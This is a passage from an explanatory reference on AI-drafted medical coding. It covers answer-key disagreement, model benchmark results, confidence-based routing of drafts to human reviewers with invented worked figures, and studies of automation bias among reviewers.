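All of these figures depend on an answer key that someone had to write. Shing and colleagues at Amazon compared two sets of codes that separate teams had assigned to the same 110 outpatient notes. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes both teams assigned divided by the number either team assigned, was 73%. After clinical coders audited every code and removed those they could not justify from the note, agreement rose only to 77%.

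In one case, the two teams had no codes in common. Both coded the patient's constipation, but with different levels of detail. One team also added a code for being unvaccinated, and the other added a code for quadriplegia. An auditor judged all four codes defensible.

The Jaccard similarity of 73% between the two teams corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84, so if one team's codes were the answer key, the other team of trained people would score only about 0.84. An AI system with the same score on those notes might be as good as either team. A system that scored 0.95 against one team's key would mostly have learned to reproduce that team's choices.

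Shing and colleagues call the remaining difference "style", meaning a coder's or hospital's policy on what to code and how much documentation to require. They described each data source's style on ten scales, such as whether coders record only the main complaint or every problem mentioned, and gave the description to Claude Opus 4.8 before it coded. Without any change to the model, its average F1 across five datasets rose from 0.418 to 0.562, and its F1 on outpatient records from several hospitals rose from 0.288 to 0.552.

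A good part of what looks like AI error is probably a mismatch with local habits, but the study doesn't show how much. Describing the style did not help on hospital stays, where F1 fell slightly from 0.488 to 0.461. The two teams that disagreed on about a quarter of their codes had nearly identical profiles on the ten scales, so the scales did not capture most of what divided them. The audit, as the paper describes it, judged the codes that each team had assigned, so if one team overlooked a condition that the rules required it to code, the difference would still look like style.

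Accepting local style as the standard is also a problem because financial incentives can influence how a hospital codes. The paper cites research in which patients in private Medicare plans, which are paid more for sicker members, had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had under traditional Medicare. An AI system that matches a hospital's coding habits perfectly could get an excellent F1 score while reproducing years of upcoding.

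Coding rules sometimes allow several answers. Under the Taiwanese rules that Lu and colleagues followed, when a hospital treats several diseases during one stay, the coder may choose any of them as the principal diagnosis. A scorer whose answer key lists only one would mark the other valid choices wrong.

Public test data also has flaws. Many researchers use MIMIC, a collection of records from one American hospital. The coders who produced its answer key worked from the full record, but researchers usually give the AI only the discharge summary, so it may be unable to find some of the correct codes. Dong and colleagues warn that an older version of MIMIC may be missing a significant number of codes. If so, a system loses points for finding conditions the coders missed.

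One remedy is to have an expert judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI. Tristan Ruhwedel and colleagues, the Berlin team behind the PET/CT study, did this in a 2026 test of ChatGPT-5 on 2,738 fictitious radiology reports. The model's code exactly matched the answer key for just over half of the reports. But in a random sample of the mismatches, the adjudicator judged the model's code the better fit more often than the key's. The exact-match rate alone therefore considerably understated ChatGPT-5's performance.

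### What AI scores by itself

Much of the scepticism about language models as medical coders goes back to a 2024 study in the journal *NEJM AI*. Researchers gave models the official description of a code and asked for the code itself. The best model, GPT-4, got 33.9% of ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8% of CPT codes exactly right, SciTechDaily reported. These results are now out of date. The study also tested memory, since the models could not look anything up and did not have to read a patient's record.

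Mount Sinai's announcement *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes how a team at the New York hospital group let the models look up codes in 2025. A model first described the diagnosis in plain words. Software then found ten similar descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records, along with how often each occurred, and the model chose among them. The team tested nine models on 500 emergency visits, and physicians and two other AI systems judged the codes without knowing who or what had assigned them. All the models did better with the lookup step, and in many cases their codes were better than those assigned by physicians. The announcement gives no percentages. The test covered only the principal diagnosis of patients who went home from the emergency department, and it compared the models with physicians rather than trained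 coders.

A hand surgery study from August 2026 found that AI got most diagnosis codes wrong, but it tested old models. HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026) reports that the researchers gave 90 patient charts to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini. The models got 91.5% of procedure codes right but only 23.9% of diagnosis codes. The charts covered just three operations, which made the procedure codes fairly easy. The most common mistake in the diagnosis codes was leaving out or confusing left and right. Carpal tunnel syndrome, for example, is G56.01 in the right arm and G56.02 in the left. When the researchers told the models to pay attention to the side, diagnosis accuracy rose to 40%. A reviewer who knows about this weakness can check the side in seconds, so if someone does check, the error is less serious than a reader might conclude from the 23.9% figure.

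Hospitals can also train a model on their own records. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model on about 100,000 discharge summaries from a hospital in Kaohsiung. Its F1 was 0.779 on the same hospital's records from late 2024, and 0.920 for the 50 most common codes alone.

The team then ran the model, without retraining, on records from a hospital in Taitung. F1 fell to 0.636 over all codes and 0.757 for the 50 most common. Recall fell from 0.752 to 0.594, so the model missed about four in ten of the correct codes. The Taitung summaries often lacked sections that the Kaohsiung doctors routinely filled in, and the hospital had a different mix of diseases. An older model's precision fell from 0.875 to 0.137 in the same test. The drop in performance at a second hospital is probably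 the most important result in the field for an office thinking of buying a coding system, because vendors' figures nearly always come from other organizations' records.

Even on the same test, results depend a good deal on how a model was trained. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) reports that studies that only prompt a general model substantially underestimate what language models can do, and that most of the gain comes from training them on coded examples. Poor results for a general chatbot therefore don't show how well a specialised product would perform.

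The most recent independent test of general models is *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, September 2026), from a Singapore university and the computer company ASUS. In the test, several models could search the official code index, code tables and guidelines while they coded discharge summaries from MIMIC. Claude Opus 4.6 did best among the models that could search freely, with a micro-F1 of 0.577 on common codes and 0.354 on rare ones. Without the search tools, its micro-F1 on rare codes fell to 0.182.

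The team also had the same model follow a fixed procedure with the four steps of the British coding standard. It did much better on rare codes, scoring 0.560, but scored almost zero on injuries and their causes, which need several matching codes. For a patient who broke a hip in a fall at home, the coder has to record the fracture, the fall and the place. The fixed procedure hardly ever found the companion codes, while the model that searched freely scored between 0.276 and 0.363. An average over all records would have hidden this failure, and a hospital with a busy trauma unit would have discovered it after submitting its claims.

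Yock and colleagues also found that between 66% and 86% of the injury-related codes missed by the freely searching models had never turned up in any search. The models had looked up and checked most of their wrong codes before submitting them, so asking the same AI to verify its own codes is unlikely to help much.

Amazon's tests used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, made by a company in which Amazon is a major investor. On hospital stays, it scored 0.488 without any description of local style. Newer models have since replaced both versions of Claude, so these figures may understate what is possible now, but they are still far too low for an office to release the codes unchecked. Models do much better on easier tasks. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 28 of 33 models scored above 0.8 F1 when they chose codes for short primary care phrases from a list of candidates.

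### Running a baseline test in one office

Before releasing any drafts, an office can run a test to find out how often AI will be wrong on its own records. It can't learn this from any of these results.

1. Write down what counts as an error. The simplest rule is that a record is wrong if a coder would have to add, remove or change at least one code. The office should note separately which errors change the payment.
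2. Draw a random sample from all the records that the AI will handle, including the long and messy ones. A vendor should not choose them.
3. Have two experienced coders code each record from the full file, without seeing the AI's draft or each other's work. Someone who has seen the draft may adopt its mistakes. How often the two agree shows how much precision the office can expect from any score.
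4. Have a third coder settle the differences under written rules. If the guidelines allow more than one answer, the key should include all of them.
5. Run the AI on the same records, with the version and settings that the office plans to use, and compare its drafts with the key.
6. Give the mismatches to an expert who does not know which codes came from the AI, and correct the key where the AI was right.
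7. Count the errors by type, by department and by effect on payment. Then score the office's existing human coding of the same records in the same way, because a decision to switch depends on the difference between the two.

The office should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model or when a new edition of the codes comes into force.

In the invented example used through the rest of this reference, an office handles 10,000 records a month and tests the AI's drafts for a random sample of 500. In 40 of those drafts, or 8%, at least one code is wrong. If the sample is typical, the AI will produce about 800 wrong drafts a month. This error rate is much lower than most of those above, and is more plausible for short outpatient records than for long hospital stays. With two codes per record, an AI that got each code right 96% of the time would make a mistake on about 8% of records.

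## Choosing which documents a person reviews

In the invented office, the AI drafts codes for 10,000 records a month and gets about 800 of them wrong. Checking would take little work if reviewers could open only those 800. Exception review is meant to approximate this by scoring every draft and sending only the doubtful ones to people. Suppose 6,000 drafts score above the office's threshold and 120 of them are wrong (2%). The other 4,000 go to reviewers, and 680 of those are wrong (17%). The reviewers then see 85% of the errors while opening 40% of the records. But the 120 wrong drafts above the threshold go out unreviewed, so at least 1.2% of the month's claims are wrong on release, however good the reviewers are.

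### Where a confidence score comes from

Many coding programs compute a probability for every code they can assign. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Alexander Measure, 2017) describes one such program at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which codes reports of workplace injuries. The program weighs the words in a report, gives each code a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1, and picks the most probable code. That code's probability is the confidence score.

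A language model writes its codes as text, so an office or vendor has to choose how to get a score from it.

- It can use the probabilities that the model computes for each fragment of text as it writes. These depend partly on how common a code is, and not only on whether it fits the record.
- It can ask the model how confident it is.
- It can run the model several times on the same record and count how often the same codes come back.
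- It can train a second program on old drafts and reviewers' corrections, to predict whether a new draft needs a change.

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but this is probably also the least reliable. A model generates "95% confident" the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that 95 out of 100 drafts with that label are right. The models that Yock and colleagues tested often checked a wrong code and kept it, and a model that does so will probably report high confidence in that code too. Comparing repeated runs has a similar weakness, because a model that misreads a note the same way ten times gets a perfect consistency score.

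Scores also tend to cover only the codes in the draft. In the invented pneumonia case, the codes for pneumonia and high blood pressure could be correct and score high even though the AI left out the respiratory failure. Dai and colleagues compared nine models, one of which was built on an older language model called BERT. That model got about 89% of its assigned codes right but found only 32% of the codes it should have. A program that gives every code a probability can at least list the ones that narrowly missed the cutoff, but a language model that writes only its chosen codes provides no such list.

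The office then has to combine the code scores into one score for the record. It can multiply them, which assumes that errors are independent, or use the lowest score in the draft. Either can work, but the office has to test the result on its own records.

### Testing whether the score means anything

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the drafts are right. Of all the drafts that score 0.90, for example, about 90% should be correct. To test this, an office takes drafts with known correct answers, groups them by score, and compares the average score in each group with the share that is correct. In the invented office, the result for a whole month might look like this:

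| Score | Drafts | Average score | Correct | Wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 3,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 30 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 3,000 | 97% | 97% | 90 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 92.5% | 93% | 140 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 1,000 | 85% | 85% | 150 |
| Below 0.80 | 1,000 | 62% | 61% | 390 |

This score is very well calibrated. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the third and fourth columns weighted by the number of drafts, is about a third of a percentage point. But a small gap matters a lot in the top group, where 1% of drafts are wrong, twice the 0.5% that the score implies.

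A score used for routing has to be calibrated and also separate right drafts from wrong ones. Since 92% of all drafts are correct, an AI that gave every draft a score of 0.92 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone decide which drafts to open. Common measures of how well a score separates right from wrong can make a coding system look better than it is. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, discuss PLM-ICD, a 2022 model that predates current AI systems. It scored above 95% on AUC-ROC, which measures how reliably a model ranks correct codes above incorrect ones. This is fairly easy because nearly all of the thousands of possible codes are obviously wrong for any patient. But PLM-ICD scored below 70% on a measure of how many highly ranked codes are correct.

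The office in the example would have only rough estimates of these monthly figures. Its baseline sample of 500 drafts would include about 300 above the 0.95 threshold, and about 6 of those would be wrong. With so few errors, the true error rate above the threshold could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.3%. An office that wants to release most of its drafts therefore needs a larger sample of high-scoring drafts than a general accuracy test provides.

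### What moving the threshold does

The same invented figures show what the office gets at each threshold.

| Threshold | Released unreviewed | Wrong among those released | Sent to reviewers | Wrong among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 7,000 | 770 (11%) |
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 120 (2.0%) | 4,000 | 680 (17%) |
| 0.90 | 8,000 | 260 (3.3%) | 2,000 | 540 (27%) |
| 0.80 | 9,000 | 410 (4.6%) | 1,000 | 390 (39%) |
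| No review | 10,000 | 800 (8.0%) | 0 | None |

A graph of the second and third columns is called a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of drafts that the office releases unreviewed, and risk is the error rate among them. With a good score, the curve starts near zero and climbs towards 8% as the office releases more drafts, whereas a useless score gives a flat curve at 8% because the released drafts are no better than the rest.

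The average error rate can make a lower threshold look safer than it is. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the error rate among released drafts only from 2% to 3.3%, but 7% of the 2,000 newly released drafts are wrong. The office therefore releases 140 more errors, or one for every 14 reviews it skips. If it instead raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99, reviewers open 3,000 more drafts to find at most 90 errors, or one in every 33 drafts.

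Where the office should stop on the curve depends on what a review costs, what an error costs, and how many of the errors the reviewers correct. A manager who picks 0.90 after seeing this table knows that roughly 260 wrong claims a month will go out unreviewed, and that knowledge could matter under the False Claims Act.

### Routing by stakes, document type and disagreement

An office that uses a single threshold treats a missing smoking history and an unsupported diagnosis of respiratory failure as equally serious. Gan and colleagues criticise many coding studies for fixing the threshold at 0.5 without justification. They note that even studies that tune it usually choose one value for all codes, although codes differ in how common they are and how serious a mistake would be.

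A better rule is to review a draft when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of the error, is more than the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $10 and always corrects the error. If the error would cost $4,400, as in the pneumonia case, the review is worth doing when the chance of an error is above about 0.2%. If the error would cost $50, the chance has to be above 20%. The office would therefore review a draft if its chance of being correct is below 0.998 in the $4,400 case, or below 0.80 in the $50 case.

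Some documents need review for reasons other than money. A wrong diagnosis can stay in a patient's history, and the law requires a person for some decisions, such as refusals of care on medical grounds in California, however confident the AI is. Routing documents by payment is also unreliable because the office usually estimates the payment from the AI's draft. If the AI misses respiratory failure in a pneumonia patient's record, the claim looks like a lower-paying pneumonia case and may never reach a reviewer.

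Routing by document type is cruder but easier to explain and audit. An office might release mammogram claims and review all surgery. For the older Taiwanese system that Lu and colleagues tested, agreement with a professional coder on the broad diagnostic category ranged from a kappa of 0.87 for infectious diseases to 0.30 for eye diseases, so eye cases would be an obvious choice for human review. But the coder put 38 stays in the eye category and the AI put only 9 there, so the AI filed at least 29 of the 38 under something else. A rule that relied on the AI's diagnosis would not have recognised those 29 as eye cases. It is safer to route by facts the office has before any coding, such as the department that treated the patient.

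Common diagnoses are also a poor guide to which hospital stays are easy. In the older version of the MIMIC hospital records, Gan and colleagues found no stay whose codes were all among the 50 most common. Even the 800 most common codes fully covered only about 20% of stays. They also report that in the newer version, only about 1% of stays have a single three-character diagnosis code, while more than half have at least six. None of the six older models whose results they cite got more than 1.1% of stays entirely right. No threshold could have helped an office using those models, because hardly any of their drafts were fit to release.

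Another option is to run two AI systems and send a record to a person when the systems disagree. *A practical tool for public health surveillance* (2015) tested an early version of this on 15,000 injury descriptions from workers' compensation claims. Two simple statistical programs each chose a code for the event that caused the injury. If they disagreed, or if their predictions were weak, a person coded the case. People coded 32% of the cases, and overall accuracy was 87%, so many errors remained.

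Disagreement works best if the two systems make different mistakes. If two systems are each wrong on 8% of 10,000 records and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 64 records. In practice, both may overlook a condition that appears only in a nursing note or misread the same abbreviation, which can make shared errors several times more common. Reviewers would also spend time on many harmless disagreements where both answers are defensible, as was often the case between Shing and colleagues' two human teams.

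An office can easily combine these methods. It can start with the cases that the law reserves for people, add document types on which the AI did badly in testing, and then apply a confidence threshold to the rest, with a stricter one for expensive claims. Disagreement between two models is probably most useful as an extra check on drafts with high confidence scores, because the threshold would miss any errors in them.

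### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold accounts for how likely the AI is to be wrong, but not for whether a person would do better. Suppose the notes for one record contradict each other, so the AI has a 60% chance of coding it correctly and a human coder has a 62% chance. For another record, the AI has a 90% chance and the coder has a 99% chance. A threshold sends the first record to a person before the second, although review would raise the chance of correct coding by two percentage points for the first and nine for the second.

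In learning to defer, developers train the system to make this comparison. They need records with the correct codes and with the codes that a human coder chose independently. For each record, the system either produces a draft or passes the record on. During training, it incurs a penalty if its draft is wrong, and also if it passes the record to a person who gets it wrong, plus a small charge for the person's time. The best policy is then to pass on a record when

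P(person is right) − P(AI is right) > cost of the person's time,

with that cost expressed on the same scale as an error. The system could also learn which coder to choose, for example by sending heart surgery to someone who specialises in it.

The method needs human decisions on both easy and hard records, made by people who had not seen the AI's draft, and few offices have such data. Once the system is running, people code only the records it passes to them, so the office stops learning how well they would code the rest. Staff also leave, and new coders may be good at different things.

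Learning to defer also usually assumes that the person codes the record alone, whereas in exception review the person sees the AI's draft and may be swayed by it. Gan and colleagues cite a 2023 radiology study which suggests that giving each case to either the AI or a person works better than having the AI advise the person. They see this approach as promising for coding but also call it speculative. Hospitals don't yet have good evidence that a trained deferral system would beat a well-chosen threshold.

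### Injury reports at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has routed work by confidence for more than a decade. Employers send it short descriptions of workplace injuries, and the bureau gives each case six codes: the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source and any secondary source. The initial coding alone took staff about 25,000 hours a year, according to *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014).

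The Bureau of Labor Statistics automatically assigns the program's best code if its confidence is above a preset threshold, and people code the rest. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* explains how to find that threshold. Experts recoded 1,000 cases to provide the correct answers. For every threshold from 0 to 100%, the bureau could then combine the program's codes above the threshold with the existing human codes below it, and see which combination was most accurate. This method accounts for human mistakes, so it achieves some of what learning to defer is meant to do.

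Human mistakes were common. The 2017 comparison was between the program and the bureau's whole manual process, which Measure defined to include automatic consistency checks and later reviews by other staff. The table gives these results and the share of codes that the program assigned in later years, which comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

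| Code | Manual process, correct | Program, correct | Automatic in 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% | 90% | 65% | 83% | 89% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% | 94% | 73% | 95% | 72% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% | 91% | 70% | 95% | 82% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% | 73% | 66% | 93% | 81% |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% | 71% | 50% | 92% | 84% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% | 91% | 73% | 94% | 79% |

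The program made 39% fewer errors than the manual process on average. The experts who supplied the reference answers agreed on only 70.4% of cases when they worked separately, and senior staff settled the differences, so some of the errors counted on both sides are probably matters of judgment. The comparison is still fairly convincing because the program and the manual process were scored against the same answers.

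The bureau introduced the program slowly, at first using it only to review codes that people had assigned (Oh, 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). In 2014 the program assigned 26% of occupation codes and no codes of any other type. It assigned about 85% of all codes by 2019 and about 92% by 2021–22.

A hospital can't expect the same result from this method. The bureau's injury descriptions are rarely longer than two sentences, and it had 1.3 million coded cases to train its program on. The bureau also routes each code separately, so a person may have to open a case for a single code. In 2019 the program assigned only 71% of source codes, so it coded at most 71% of cases completely. In a hospital, one doubtful code is enough to hold the whole claim.

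### Death certificates

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the CDC, codes the causes of about three million American deaths a year. Its current system, MedCoder, went into production on 6 June 2022. CDC's *MedCoder* describes the system as a combination of machine learning and written rules. The software first standardises spelling and terms. A machine learning model then codes the more frequent causes, and an older program applies fixed rules to select the underlying cause of death.

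MedCoder selects cases for people partly by type. It rejects complex causes of death and those that are often miscoded, and people code or review them, according to HHS's *MedCoder*, an entry in the US health department's list of AI systems. The entry reports that MedCoder codes over 85% of deaths automatically, up from 70–75% under the previous system. CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death* puts the share at nearly 90%. An NCHS official said in Popular Science's *Machine learning is finally helping us track COVID deaths faster* that the software takes minutes, while manual review might take a couple of weeks.

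HHS describes MedCoder's automatic coding as accurate but gives no error rate for it or for human coders on the same certificates. Its accuracy is therefore less well documented than the injury program's. A rise in the share of certificates coded automatically could mean either that the software had improved or that the agency had become less cautious about what it released.

### How routing fails

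The most damaging failure is a wrong draft with a high confidence score. In the invented office, 30 of the 3,000 drafts that score 0.99 or more are wrong. These errors may share a cause. If the AI has learned a wrong pattern from old records, such as adding a complication whenever a certain drug appears, it can give a high score to every draft with that error. Raising the threshold hardly helps then, because the wrong drafts are among those with the highest scores.

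New codes cause a related problem. A program that spreads a total probability of 1 over the codes it was trained on gives no probability to a new code, so it has to choose an old one. If the new condition resembles an old one, the program may give the wrong code a high score. American diagnosis codes change every year, so coding offices that use them face this problem regularly. A language model that can search the current code tables can do better, provided it finds the new code.

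Both statistical agencies faced this problem when COVID-19 arrived, and both had staff handle the affected records. The death-certificate software then in use could not accept U07.1, the new code for the disease, so staff at first coded every such record by hand, according to conference slides from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM). The National Center for Health Statistics' *COVID-19 Death Data and Resources* reported that the software coded 80% of deaths within minutes, while most COVID-19 deaths had to be coded by a person, which took an average of seven days. Manual coding was slow but safer than having the software file the deaths under an older code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sent every 2020 injury case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to its staff, whatever its score. It later added such cases to the training data and returned to automatic coding.

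A new edition of a whole classification is harder to handle, because no keyword picks out the affected cases. In 2023, when the bureau adopted a new injury classification, the share of codes assigned automatically fell for all five kinds of injury code. For the nature of the injury, it fell from 95% to 72%. The share rose for occupation codes, which belong to a separate system. The bureau does not give a reason, but the pattern fits Measure's warning in 2017 that new classifications could force a return to manual coding until there was enough new training data. An office should plan for extra reviewers in the months when it switches to a new edition.

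Changes in the documents are easier to miss. Discharge summaries at the hospital where Dai and colleagues trained their model usually had five sections, including operation notes and pathology reports. At the second hospital, where the model did much worse, the most common layout had three. A hospital that changes its template could see a similar drop in performance overnight, and the model's confidence scores might not drop with it. Wording can also change while the form stays the same. *Real-Time Classification of Causes of Death Using AI*, a study of Portugal's automatic coder, raises the concern that doctors may fill in death certificates differently when many people are dying and hospitals are under pressure.

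Long records can cause the same problem. About 15% of the training records in Dai and colleagues' study were too long for the model, so the team cut them to fit. Newer models can read much more, but a system may still drop part of a very long record, and the score then reflects only the remaining text. An office can guard against these failures by checking the document before looking at the score. If a section is missing, the layout is unfamiliar or the software has cut the text, the record goes to a person even if the draft scores 0.99. To catch problems that nobody anticipates, Measure recommends holding back a sample of cases for people to code and reassessing the program continually.

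## Whether reviewers notice wrong AI output

In the invented office, exception review sends reviewers 4,000 drafts a month, of which 680 are wrong. The catch rate is the share of those 680 that reviewers notice and correct. In experiments where people check automated advice, comparable rates range from about 20% to more than 80%, depending on who is checking and the kind of mistake.

### Automation bias and anchoring

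*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that look for security holes in software, describes two forms of automation bias from human factors research: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. With the pneumonia draft from the earlier example, a reviewer could make the first kind of error by accepting the code for kidney failure, which the doctors had ruled out, or the second by overlooking the respiratory failure that the AI left out. A reviewer who accepts a wrong draft because she doesn't know the coding rule is not showing automation bias, since she would have made the same mistake alone.

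Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a pathologist would estimate by herself that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous. She sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. Researchers measure the shift with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − own answer) / (AI's answer − own answer) = (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5

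A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its answer. If the true figure is 35%, anchoring has improved her estimate. Diagnosis codes don't lie on a scale like this, so anchoring is harder to measure in coding. It might show up when a coder swaps a wrong diabetes code for a neighbouring one without checking whether the patient has diabetes.

To separate automation bias from ignorance, researchers need each person's judgment of the same case with and without AI advice. Wrong advice probably caused an error if the person was right without it and wrong after seeing it, but probably didn't if she was wrong both times. Researchers often plant wrong advice because a good AI system makes too few mistakes to study, and because planting lets them choose which mistakes people see. They can measure anchoring even when the advice is right, by checking whether answers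 move towards it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI. At least two weeks later, the specialists judged the same images again with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a working program that did well on about half the images and badly on the others, so the study could use its real mistakes. In each round, the specialists had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

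An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with AI, a specialist moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. Those 38 cases give the study's automation bias rate of about 7%, and Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all 560 judgments, including those where the AI was right, so it does not mean the specialists caught 93% of the AI's mistakes.

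The AI still made estimates more accurate on average. Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But when the AI led someone to move an estimate across the 25% threshold, which could affect a patient's test, the change was more often harmful than helpful.

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. It occurred in 19 of 280 judgments each with and without the countdown. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases and such wide variation, that difference could be due to chance. Anchoring, measured by a version of the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase.

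The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI. People who estimate cell percentages by eye give somewhat different answers on different days, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the 38 changes.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they made mistakes on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. These figures compare right advice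 with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done on the same images with no advice.

The experiment closest to office work used people with no special training. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, including errors that resembled those of real language models. Each worker saw ten tables, with the source and the rules on the same screen. The researchers scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

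| What was wrong with the figure | Share of workers' checks that caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as one with two digits swapped | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Number that broke the definition rules | 31% |

Each kind of mistake has a counterpart in medical coding. A code for the left wrist instead of the right is like a number from the wrong cell, and a reviewer can catch it by comparing two words. A code for a condition that doctors suspected and later ruled out is like a number that breaks the rules. The condition appears in the record, so only someone who knows the guidelines will recognize the error. Professional coders know their rules far better than these workers knew the emissions rules, so they should do better than 31%, but they probably still catch easy errors more often than hard ones.

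The workers also rejected correct figures. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but recognising that took some knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity, and workers judged it correctly only 21% of the time. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and cadets at the West Point military academy both rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

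Beck and colleagues had surveyed some of the workers about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of it missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were correct or wrong. Workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so a manager could not have used time per item to find the misses.

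### Professionals and language models

Research on language models has similar findings but offers fewer usable numbers. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a current language model showed significant automation bias when it was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation with invented breast imaging cases, doctors with more training were much less susceptible to this bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The study had few participants, and the paper recommends confirming the effect in larger groups. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an older diagnostic experiment with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice pushed accuracy below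 the level they reached without AI, so an average across both can hide the harm.

Answering patients' messages through hospital software is more like reviewing coding drafts. The AI writes a reply, and the doctor sends it, edits it or starts again. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools, mostly based on now outdated GPT models. In one simulation with cancer patients' questions, about 7% of the unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, so a doctor needed to check them.

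In live use, clinicians took up only 12% to 20% of the drafts in three of the early programmes. In one of these, they used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another hospital, doctors kept the AI's pleasantries but made substantive changes, and they spent more time reading without replying any faster. This suggests that doctors were not accepting drafts blindly, but heavy editing does not prove that they found the dangerous mistakes. The studies in live systems mostly measured use, time and opinions. Ignoring a draft also makes more work for a coder, who must then code the whole record, than for a doctor, who can type two sentences.

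### How far the results carry over to coders

No published experiment seems to have given professional medical coders AI drafts with planted errors and counted how many they corrected. Studies like the German one on PET/CT reports measure the final accuracy of people coding with AI help, which doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes they overlooked.

Statistical offices faced a version of this problem before AI. In dependent verification, a second coder sees the first coder's answer and confirms or changes it. In independent verification, the second coder works from the record alone, and the office compares the two answers. The National Center for Health Statistics had staff carry out dependent verification of coded death records for a study it issued around 1980. Experience with both methods suggested that dependent verification suited simple items such as age, sex and place of birth,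 while independent verification was much more accurate for medical coding. Reviewing an AI draft is also dependent verification, although the first answer comes from AI instead of a person.

Coders may do better than the participants in many experiments because they are experts reviewing claims as part of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker in the three that gave experts a task from their own work. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts a task from their own work.

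But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts reading mammograms, and they failed to catch most of the wrong suggestions, perhaps partly because radiologists, unlike coders, cannot look up the right answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so it is risky to assume that one profession's catch rate applies to another.

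Wrong advice was also common in these experiments, making up 30% of the later mammography suggestions and four of the seven scored emissions figures. In the invented office, 17% of the drafts in the queue are wrong, and only 8% would be under full review. Rarer errors may be harder to catch, especially late in a shift. The experiments therefore support the finding that reviewers miss many errors, and more when the check is difficult, but they don't give a miss rate that a coding office can adopt.

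### Deciding before seeing the draft

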